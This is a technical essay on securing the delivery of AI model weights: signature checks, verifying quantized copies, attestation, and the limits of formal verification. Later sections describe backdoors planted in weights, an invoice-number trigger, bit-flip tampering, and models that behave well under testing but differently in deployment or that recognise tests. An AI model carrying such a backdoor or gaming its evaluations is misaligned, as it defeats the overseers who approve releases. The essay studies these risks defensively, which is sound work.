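Suppose a company runs the detailed client in KServe. The client requires two of three signatures, uses SHA-256 and gets its floor from the control plane. For each assumption, the reviewer should ask who can vouch for it and what would happen if it were false.

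| Assumption | Who vouches for it | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|
| **Keys:** thieves hold at most one | The three key holders and whoever manages their key storage | A signature that no holder remembers making; possibly nothing, if nobody reviews the signatures |
| **Hash function:** nobody can produce two files with the same digest | Cryptographers who have tried to break SHA-256; the library's proof covers only the code | A published attack, or two files with the same SHA-256 digest but different SHA-512 digests |
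| **Compiler:** the compiled client does what its source code says | The compiler's developers and the team that builds the client | Failed test cases, or different results from two compilers |
| **Hardware:** it computes correctly and keeps other programs out of protected memory | The manufacturer and the data centre's operator | Different digests from repeated hashes of one file; a hidden backdoor might show nothing |
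| **Clock:** it is never more than δ behind | The operator of the time service | A difference from an independent clock, or acceptance of expired metadata |
| **Configuration:** every route to the server has the check switched on, with the right keys and floor | The team that runs the cluster | The server starts with a release that it should refuse |
| **Loader:** loading changes only what the model says | The framework's developers and the team that chooses its version | An unexpected program, file change or network connection during loading |

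A named person should sign off each row and attach the evidence. "The cloud provider handles it" is not evidence.

The reviewer can test the configuration directly. On a server with the same settings as production and a floor of 8, the reviewer tries to start

1. release 9 with one byte changed,
2. release 9 with only one signature,
3. release 7 with two valid signatures,
4. release 9 with its tokenizer missing from the manifest,
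5. the genuine release 9.

The server should refuse the first four and start the fifth. If it also refuses the fifth, the other refusals are weak evidence, because the client may be broken. The reviewer should repeat the tests after every change to the settings. A separate test should change a file on disk and restart only the model server, since KServe's client does not run again in that case.

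## Covering weights that are quantized or converted after signing

The detailed client accepts files only if their root digest equals digest(active), which comes from a manifest that at least two signers approved. Many operators instead run a smaller copy that somebody else computed, often a stranger on a public hub, and the copy's digest is not in the original manifest. The client must either refuse all such copies or have some other way to link a copy to the release it came from.

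### What quantization does to the file

*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) describes quantization as the standard way to deploy large models with less memory. Going from 16 bits per weight to four shrinks a 140 GB model to 35 GB, plus a small amount of metadata.

Block formats divide the weights into small groups and store one scale for each group. Every weight then becomes a whole number, its code, which the model server multiplies by the scale. In a simplified example with four weights,

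```
weights              0.12   −0.31   0.07   0.28
codes, scale 0.040      3      −8      2      7
codes, scale 0.045      3      −7      2      6
```

The first scale gives 0.12, −0.32, 0.08 and 0.28, which is closer to the originals. A quantizer may try many scales for each group and keep the one with the smallest error. If two scales have nearly the same error, a tiny difference in the arithmetic can change which one the quantizer keeps, and therefore change several codes.

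The developer's signature doesn't cover these new bytes. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but that signature only shows who signed. A dishonest converter could start from different weights, or change a few codes at the end, and the signature would still verify. It would also verify if the converter were honest but an attacker had broken into their computer and tampered with the copy before it was signed.

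### 198 popular repositories

In October 2026, Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how often an outsider has enough information to check a copy. They studied GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, of which 198 were in scope, and looked for four things:

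- the full-precision weights,
- the version of the quantizer,
- the calibration file, if the publisher used one,
- the build environment, such as the compiler, its settings and the type of processor.

The calibration file (llama.cpp calls it an "imatrix") records which weights matter most on some sample text, so the quantizer can round those weights more carefully.

No repository had all four. This was almost inevitable, because GGUF has no standard field for the quantizer's version or the build environment. Of the 198 repositories, 148 lacked only the version and environment. That figure is generous, because it counts a fine-tuned model's weights as available even when only the parent model's weights are public. Under a stricter rule that the repository itself must include a full-precision file, 111 had the weights and any calibration file. The page descriptions for 19 repositories listed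 the llama.cpp version, but none listed the compiler or the type of processor used for the build.

The 0 of 198 figure measures what publishers disclose. A file with no build record can still be reproduced by someone who guesses the build correctly, and Liu and Tsai found that at least three of the 198 can be. Nobody has tried to rebuild the rest, so the true rate of reproducibility is unknown.

### Rebuilding eight files

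Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild two files from each of four repositories belonging to one publisher, who provides full-precision weights and calibration files and names the llama.cpp version. One file in each pair uses about eight bits per weight (Q8_0) and the other about four (Q4_K_M). A rebuild succeeded if every tensor (array of weights) in the file matched bit for bit.

| Information used | Files matched on x86 | Files matched on arm64 |
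|---|---|---|
| The publisher's description | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus the recipe | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| The same, plus a compiler setting | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The recipe lists the format of each tensor. "Q4_K_M" names a standard mixture of formats, but for some models the publisher had changed the mixture without changing the name. A verifier can read the actual recipe in the file's header. However, a dishonest publisher could choose a recipe that stores an important tensor at very low precision, and a rebuild that copied this recipe would still match the published file. An approver should therefore choose or review the recipe beforehand.

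The file that failed on both processors came from an older llama.cpp version, whose quantizer varies with the processor of the machine that compiles it. The best attempt matched 170 of the file's 339 tensors. The other two failures on arm64 each involved one tensor with blocks of zeros, which the two processor types store as different codes with the same meaning.

Seven of eight is probably better than one would get with most other publishers, since this one discloses more than they do. Liu and Tsai also compared only the tensors, because llama.cpp writes the calibration file's path on the publisher's disk into the rest of the file. That part also holds the tokenizer and chat template, so a verifier who compares only the tensors has to check those separately.

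Verifiers also can't count on recreating the calibration file. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text and weights, and none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. The typical difference was about 0.006%, but using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. The publisher therefore has to supply the original calibration file and record its digest. Liu and Tsai also tried one conversion of the developer's files to a 16-bit GGUF file, and the result matched exactly.

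### One compiler setting

The compiler setting controls how the program computes a·b + c. Some processors can do this in one fused operation that rounds once, while separate operations round twice. With three significant digits and 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60, for example,

```
separate    1.23 × 4.56 = 5.6088, rounded to 5.61;   5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01
fused       5.6088 − 5.60 = 0.0088
```

A difference like this can decide a near-tie between two scales. In the llama.cpp version that Liu and Tsai tested most closely, the standard arm64 build fuses these operations and the standard x86 build does not. They quantized one model with 1.5 billion weights into four formats on both processors. The standard builds' outputs differed in three formats, but all four matched when fusing was switched off. Each program gave the same bytes on every rerun on the same machine, so a publisher who tests only that will not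 notice the problem.

Switching off fusing raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%. The standard error was 0.005, so the true increase may be zero. The measurement covered only one model, one format and one collection of text, but a large increase elsewhere would be surprising, since the setting mostly matters when two scales are almost equally good.

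A proposal to make this setting the default in llama.cpp dates from July 2026 and was still open in September. The problem also occurs outside AI. 3GPP's *Resolve #883 "Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour"* reports that Apple's compiler began fusing by default in version 14, and a program's output then no longer matched bit for bit. The developers fixed this with the same setting.

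### Integrity for a derived file

For a derived file, integrity means that the file equals the output of a named transformation on named inputs. Let T be the quantizer, W the full-precision weights, θ the recipe, C the calibration file, A the accompanying parts such as the tokenizer, and E the build environment. The copy Q has to satisfy

> Q = T(W, θ, C, A, E)

To add this to the detailed client, let x stand for an approved choice of θ, C, A and E, and write T(r, x) for the result of applying it to release r. A new event records a copy after somebody has checked it:

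```
Derive(r, x, d)   when x ∈ settings  and  d = root(T(r, x))
                  then derived := derived ∪ {(d, r)}
```

The client may then load files F if root(F) = digest(active) or (root(F), active) ∈ derived. The small model's integrity invariant changes in the same way, to

> loaded = digest(installed) ∨ (loaded, installed) ∈ derived

The pair has to include r, the number of the release that the copy came from. Suppose the floor is 8 and somebody makes a new four-bit copy of release 7. The copy has a new digest, a recent date and perhaps a new signature. If the client numbered copies separately, it could accept this one as the latest and put the old weights back in service. With r in the pair, the floor and any withdrawn approvals apply to the copy as they do to the original.

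The guard d = root(T(r, x)) makes sense only if T(r, x) has a single value. In Event-B, the modeller has to prove that T is a function before using this notation. If x leaves out the environment, T is not a function, and the best available claim is

> ∃ E: Q = T(W, θ, C, A, E)

To refuse a file on this basis, a verifier would have to show that no honest environment could have produced it. Liu and Tsai ran into this problem with another model from the same publisher. Their four rebuilds gave three different files, none of which matched the published one. The publisher had most likely used a fifth environment, but the comparison can't rule out tampering. If there are only a few possible environments and the verifier knows them all, checking each one also works.

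A verifier might instead accept small differences. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, the compiler setting alone changed 0.22% of the weights, usually by about a twentieth as much as changing a code by one would. This makes crude tampering detectable, but a verifier that must allow for several environments could miss about two million such changes spread evenly through the model. Exact equality is also much easier to work with in a proof.

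### Checking a random sample

When the output is unique, it is tempting to rebuild only part of the file. Suppose an attacker has altered 0.1% of the blocks, and the verifier rebuilds n blocks chosen independently at random. The chance of finding at least one altered block is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, and

> 1 − 0.999ⁿ ≥ 0.95
>
> n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 checks are enough for a file of any size. The location of the changes doesn't matter, as long as the attacker has to commit to the file before the verifier picks the blocks.

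However, the attacker chooses how many blocks to alter. If m of N blocks are altered and the verifier checks k different ones, the chance of finding a change is

> 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights, which gives the following numbers.

| Altered blocks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
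|---|---|
| 27,000 (0.1%) | 3,000 |
| 100 | 800,000 |
| 10 | 7 million |
| 1 | 26 million |

Changing a few blocks can be enough to change an answer. Liu and Tsai edited the numbers that represent a single word in the 1.5-billion-weight model, changing each code by at most one. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Those numbers fill six of about six million blocks, so checking 3,000 random blocks would have found the change about 0.3% of the time. The edit also passed all of Liu and Tsai's statistical tests.

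The trick worked on two of the three prompts they tried. They didn't show that such a small edit can do serious harm, but a verifier has no good reason to assume it can't.

Sampling may also save less work than it appears to. To rebuild one block, the verifier needs the original weights for that block and proof that they belong to the signed release. If the manifest has only one digest per large file, the verifier must download and hash the whole file anyway, so a full rebuild is a better use of the effort.

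### Who has to be trusted

Rebuilding requires the least trust but the most information. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) lists three requirements for rebuilding software: the complete set of build tools, a deterministic environment, and about as much computing power as the original build. For weights, the verifier also needs the full-precision originals, which many developers keep secret.

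Most users will not rebuild the converted weights themselves. Liu and Tsai propose that the converter sign a list of its inputs and that independent rebuilders publish signed results in a public log. One honest rebuilder is enough to detect a false copy, but the client still needs a rule for conflicting results. A rule that requires matching results from two of three rebuilders, like the signature rule in the small client, would tolerate one dishonest rebuilder.

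With hardware attestation, nobody has to repeat the conversion. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe how a trusted execution environment could quantize a secret model:

1. The environment starts from a known software image and creates a key pair. The hardware signs a statement about both.
2. The developer checks the statement, encrypts the weights so that only this environment can read them, and sends them.
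3. The environment decrypts and quantizes the weights, then hashes both versions.
4. It returns the copy in encrypted form and publishes a hardware-signed statement that links the two digests.

A different paper with a similar name, *Attestable Audit* (2026), explains that for a software build, such a statement certifies that source code with one digest, built under a configuration with another digest, yields a program with a given measurement. The same kind of statement about weights covers one particular run, so it doesn't require the conversion to give the same output every time. Attestation is therefore useful for conversion methods that run on graphics processors and may not produce the same bytes twice.

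The user has to trust the hardware vendor and the approved quantizer. Researchers disagree somewhat about physical attacks. Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption to stop an attacker with access to the machine. In *Kettle*, a paper on their company's system for attested software builds, Arko and Asad (2026) exclude invasive physical attacks, which they say can break the hardware's guarantees. Excluding these attacks is the safer assumption for a proof.

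Attestation also doesn't remove the need for reproducible builds, because a verifier has to know the correct measurement of the software image that did the conversion. In Kettle, anyone can rebuild that image from public source code and compare the measurements. But one reproducible image can convert many models.

A signed record without special hardware is cheaper but gives weaker evidence. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for such records. It is an individual's draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which has not adopted it as a standard. In the March version, the record contains the digests of the original and the copy, the quantization method, the name and digest of the quantizer program, and the errors in each layer. Verifiers should reject copies whose errors are too large.

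These error limits should catch careless or heavy tampering, but they may miss a few small edits. Some blocks have much smaller scales than others in the same layer, so changing a code in one of those blocks by 1 can leave the layer's largest error unchanged and barely affect its average error.

A second version of the draft followed on 26 August 2026. According to Liu and Tsai, it still does not require the calibration file or the details needed to recreate the build environment. The quantizer program's digest identifies the program but doesn't help someone who has no copy of it or uses a different type of processor. Arko and Asad say that without hardware support a provenance record is just a claim. That is fair if nobody can repeat the work, but if the record includes every input and those inputs can produce only one output, anyone with access to them can test the claim. Atlas, a framework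 by Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), combines records with trusted hardware and public logs to track a model from training to deployment.

| Method | What the user has to trust | Needs a unique output? |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the copy oneself | One's own computer and build tools | Yes, or a short list of possible outputs |
| Published results from rebuilders | Enough of the rebuilders, and access to the complete log | Yes, or a short list of possible outputs |
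| Hardware attestation | The hardware vendor, the approved quantizer and whoever has physical access to the machine | No |
| Signed record | The signer and the security of the signer's computer | No |

With every method, the user must also trust the original weights, since harmful weights can pass through an honest conversion.

A simpler option for a developer that makes its own quantized copies is to include them in the signed release. Before signing, signers a and b each rebuild the copies on separate machines, using the same recipe and calibration file, with fusing switched off. They sign only if the digests match. The manifest lists the copies like any other files, so the client needs no new rule. An attacker who controls only one of the machines can't get both signers to sign an altered copy.

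## Why a proof of delivery does not establish how the model behaves

All of the client's checks depend on an earlier decision to sign the release. "Approved" means that at least two key holders signed it, and the delivery proofs assume nothing else about it. If the signers mistakenly approved harmful weights, the proofs would still be correct and the servers would run those weights.

### A backdoored release that satisfies every invariant

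Suppose that release 9 processes invoices, and an engineer who helps train it adds a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's behaviour when the input contains a secret trigger. The trigger is a particular 12-digit invoice number. The model approves payment of any invoice with that number and otherwise behaves normally.

The engineer inserts the backdoor before anyone computes a digest. Testers then try a million invoices with random numbers. There are 10¹² possible numbers, so their chance of hitting the trigger is about one in a million. The results look good, signers a and b sign, and the client installs the release. The invariants for authorisation, integrity and rollback protection all hold. The integrity check also protects the backdoor, because the client would reject a copy with it removed.

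A modeller could try to put behaviour into the proof. Let Good be the set of harmless releases, and add the invariant installed ∈ Good. For Install, the obligation becomes

> |sigs(r)| ≥ 2, d = digest(r), r ≥ floor ⊢ r ∈ Good

The proof fails because none of the hypotheses mentions Good. As with the floor, the formula we cannot prove is also the missing guard, but this time no program can evaluate it. The modeller could instead add the guard r ∈ Good to Sign, and the proof would succeed, but it would rest on the assumptions that signers never make mistakes and that thieves sign only harmless weights.

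Establishing how the model behaves requires a proof about the weights themselves. Such a proof needs a formal specification of the desired behaviour, a method of analysis that is computationally feasible for a large network, and a way to deal with backdoors that tests may be unable to find.

### Writing down the wanted behaviour

A theorem about a network N usually has the form

> ∀ x ∈ P: N(x) ∈ Q

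where P contains the inputs of interest and Q the acceptable outputs. This works well when engineers can define both sets with numbers. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied 45 small networks, prototypes for a system called ACAS Xu that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice. One property says that "clear of conflict" must not get the best score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They proved it for all 42 networks that they checked.

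Even here, one of the formulas was wrong. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The tool found violations in 35 of 36 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, which the formula did not account for.

For a language model, P is every text that somebody could type, and Q would have to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones, which nobody has a formula for. A modeller could define Q with a second network, a classifier C that scores answers for harm, and try to prove that C(N(x)) < 0.5 for every prompt x. This condition is precise, but a harmful answer satisfies it whenever C wrongly scores that answer below 0.5.

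### Why checking every input is expensive

The ACAS Xu networks are built from ReLU nodes, which compute max(0, z), so each node either passes on its value z or outputs zero. When each node is fixed to one of these cases, the network is a linear function that standard methods can check quickly. But 300 nodes allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of them by splitting a node into its two cases only when necessary. Even so, proving a single property for 41 networks took four and a half days of total computing time, and the tool timed out on four more.

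Katz and colleagues also argued that finding a counterexample is NP-complete. It is quick to check a proposed solution to such a problem, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Their argument translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. In 3-SAT, one looks for true or false values that make at least one of the three terms in every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU node can evaluate a clause:

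> y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The result is 1 if any term is 1, and 0 otherwise. The sum of the results is the number of satisfied clauses, so a solution exists exactly when some input makes this sum equal the total number of clauses.

The proof had a gap, because a network's inputs can also be fractions. To force each input x close to 0 or 1, Katz and colleagues required that

> 0 ≤ max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) ≤ ε

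for some small ε. But x = 0.5 meets this requirement too, since both terms are then 0. If every input is 0.5, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5 and the clause counts as satisfied, so every formula appears to have a solution. Requiring the sum to equal ε exactly would leave only x = 0 and x = 1.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired this step and another gap in the proof, and showed that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives a matching result for the question a verifier wants to answer: whether the output stays below a limit for every input in a region.

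These results are about the worst case, so they don't show that any particular network is hard to verify. Developers can also train networks in ways that make proofs easier.

### How large the verified networks are

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) covers a contest between 13 verification tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), with proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for the other 1,182. It calculates bounds on each node's value over the whole input region. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases.

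Most of the networks are tiny compared with language models, so a score of 94% does not mean the field has nearly finished.

| Problem set | Parameters | Problems | What the tools have to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | About 4,000 | 1,080 | Reworded sentences keep their classification |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | The network gives suitable turning advice |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | Small changes to a picture don't change its label |
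| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | The same |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | The same, for changes to between one and 150,528 pixels |

The table describes the problems set in the contest, whether or not they were solved. A model with 70 billion weights is about 500 times as large as the biggest network in the table. Language models are transformers, and the transformers in the contest are about a millionth the size of that model. They have two or three layers and label about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

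The benchmark set closest to language models is safeNLP. A larger model first turns each sentence into numbers, and a small network then classifies them, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The property being checked covers a box of numbers that contains several rewordings of one sentence. It does not cover the larger model, and a new rewording could fall outside the box.

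In image classification, provable accuracy can be well below ordinary accuracy. One network, trained to make proofs easier, labelled 83.5% of test images correctly. The verification tool α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0% that the label stays correct under every change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range per pixel. The tool reached its 1,000-second limit on another 6.6%.

The verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one incorrect result or failed to give a valid counterexample, and the winner had one such failure. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

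### Backdoors that tests cannot find

The testers in the invoice example were unlucky in a predictable way, and one might hope that cleverer tests would find the trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that sometimes no efficient test can. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier h that approves or refuses loans. The company delivers a different classifier, which works roughly like this:

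```
h̃(x) = −h(x)   if the last digits of x contain a valid signature
        h(x)    otherwise
```

Here 1 means approve and −1 means refuse. Anyone with the secret key can reverse a decision by adjusting the last digits of numbers in the application, such as the loan amount. Without the key, finding even one application that h and h̃ treat differently would amount to forging a signature. The result applies to any classifier, but it assumes that the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions. Someone who could inspect the weights might find the part that checks signatures.

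A second result covers testers who have the weights and all the training data. The company uses the agreed training method and unaltered data, and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. No efficient test can then distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one. The result assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, and covers two fairly simple training methods, random Fourier features and a type of ReLU network with one hidden layer. Developers train large language models differently. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers "is impossible". That is too broad for testers who hold the weights, as the signers of a release normally do, but nobody has proved that such testers could always find a backdoor in a large language model.

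The second result also limits verification. If a training method allows undetectable backdoors, a fast and correct verifier can't usually certify even the clean networks as robust, because the certificates would distinguish them from the backdoored ones. A method whose networks fast verifiers can usually certify therefore leaves little room for undetectable backdoors of this kind. This seems a good reason to choose training methods that make proofs easier, at least for small classifiers.

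Goldwasser and colleagues consider several ways to remove a backdoor without finding it:

- The company could prove that it ran the training program correctly, with random numbers it did not choose. This costs much more than ordinary training, and doesn't help if the bank also relies on the company to design the training.
- The bank could train the classifier a little further, but backdoors based on signatures can survive this.
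- The bank could add random noise to each application. It would need to know how large a change the trigger makes, and too much noise would make the classifier useless.

A later paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), removes backdoors when the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. If the correct answer f is linear, for example, then

> f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

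for any r. The user picks r at random and asks the model about x + r and r instead of x. Both look random, so neither is likely to contain the trigger. Nobody knows a similar identity for the correct answer to a question in English.

### Behaviour that people have proved

It would still be wrong to say that behaviour is unprovable. The best-studied property is local robustness, which says that small changes to one input x don't change the network's choice:

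> ∀ x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ ⇒ label(x′) = label(x)

A model is locally robust at an input x if changing each input value by at most δ never changes the model's classification. At one input, Katz and colleagues proved this for δ = 0.025 and found a counterexample for δ = 0.05. At another, they proved it for every δ they tried, but the running time rose from 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 to about four hours at δ = 0.1. A proof at x rules out any trigger that changes each value of x by at most δ, but it does not cover larger triggers or other inputs.

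Some proofs limit the effect of poisoned training data. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2021) split the data into separate parts, train one model on each and let the models vote. Suppose 30 of 50 models choose one label and 20 choose another. Each example that an attacker adds goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Four added examples could narrow the vote to 26 against 24 but not change the result. The proof applies only if the training program works as described, so it doesn't cover the engineer who planted the invoice backdoor.

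Another line of work studies changes to the weights after delivery, which the delivery proof does not cover. Attackers can sometimes flip bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows, and so change weights that the server has already checked and loaded. Flipping the first bit of an 8-bit weight can turn 85 into −43. In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) try to prove that no permitted set of flips changes the network's choice for any input in a given region. They succeeded for most of the ordinary networks they tested, which had between 30 and 5,120 hidden nodes and faced up to four flipped bits per attacked weight. A 70-billion-weight model stored at four bits per weight has 280 billion possible single flips, so the proof would have to cover far more cases even for one input.

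Proofs about behaviour also leave a gap between the network they analyse and the code that runs. A verifier often analyses an exported copy of the network and assumes exact arithmetic, whereas the server rounds. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their own tool also rounds, so its results are not strictly guaranteed. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) uses one definition of a network both to run it and to prove things about it in Lean, which also checks certificates produced by outside verifiers. The fast routines for graphics processors remain unverified, and TorchLean marks them as such. For a delivery pipeline, the theorem should state the digest of the file it covers, because the exported copy and the file on the server have different digests.

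### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend such proofs to much more capable systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof others can check. This approach is attractive because a proof covers every case the world model allows, while tests only sample a system's behaviour.

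The proof could instead be about a much smaller program that checks the AI system's plans before anyone carries them out. Kobayashi and colleagues' car, with its verified switch that takes control away from the AI system, works on a similar principle. In the invoice example, a payment program could block any payment that has no matching order, whatever the model outputs. The backdoor would still be in the weights, but it could not cause such a payment. This avoids the need to analyse a large network or detect the backdoor.

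Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof applies to a model of the world and not to the world itself. He doubts that anyone could model the most important threats accurately enough or measure the starting conditions well enough. A supporter of formal verification can answer that the guarantee is explicitly relative to the world model and can be probabilistic. That is a fair answer for payments, where the rules are clear and every transaction passes through a program. It is much weaker for a chatbot, whose effects depend on what people do after reading its answers, and Dickson seems to have the better argument there.

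### Behaviour after a return to old weights

Release numbers record the order in which signers issued the releases, and a later release can behave worse. Release 10 might answer faster than release 9 but more often obey malicious instructions hidden in web pages. The client will accept release 10, and once its minimum accepted release number reaches 10, it will refuse release 9, even though release 9 is safer.

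Reissuing the old weights restores the same network, but its answers depend on other things as well:

> answer = N(weights, standing instructions, tools, stored data, message)

Suppose release 7 had no access to email in March. By September, release 9 can send email and reads notes it saved during earlier conversations. When release 9 proves faulty, the operator reissues release 7's weights as release 10. Those weights now run with an email tool and notes written by release 9, perhaps including instructions that an attacker persuaded it to save. Nobody has tested this combination, even though every component may have a valid signature.

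The signers can reduce the problem by listing the standing instructions and permitted tools in the manifest, so that the old versions return with the weights. Stored data is harder to handle, because deleting the notes may destroy customers' work, and restoring an old copy brings back any faults it had. The operator should at least test the complete combination of weights, instructions, tools and stored data before the signers approve it.

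Rolling back or withdrawing a release does not affect copies that other people already have. The floor, the list of approvals and the expiring permissions only affect clients that check them. Someone who downloaded release 9 while it was public can load it next year with a program that checks none of them. Publishing weights is effectively permanent, so it should require stronger evidence than putting them on servers that the operator controls.

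### Binding test results to a digest

In practice, approval mostly rests on tests. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). A delivery check could not have detected this problem, because a signature on the weights would be valid however the model behaved.

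A pipeline can at least make sure that test results belong to the weights it installs. The tester signs a record such as

```
model           digest of the files that the server loads
configuration   digest of the instructions, tool list and server version
test            digest of the questions and the scoring program
result          0 harmful answers to 10,000 questions
```

and Install gets an extra guard, which requires a record with the right model and configuration and a good enough result. An operator then can't reuse release 8's results for release 9, or results for the full-precision weights for a quantized copy. The second mistake can be serious, because Egashira and colleagues built models that behave well at full precision and badly after quantization.

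A signed record of tests doesn't show that the tests took place. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the tests inside a trusted execution environment. If the hardware is sound, this can show that a particular test program ran on particular weights, but someone still has to judge whether the test questions were good.

Even accurately reported test results can miss many failures. If each answer has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in 10,000 independent tests is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This is about 5% when p = 0.0003, so we can't confidently rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000. At that rate, ten million requests a day would produce about 3,000 harmful answers.

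The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble real use and that the model treats both alike. An attacker who knows a trigger breaks the first assumption. The second has become less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that models now distinguish tests from real deployment more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. A model that recognises the 10,000 questions as a test could earn a perfect record, and that record would carry the right digest and a valid signature.
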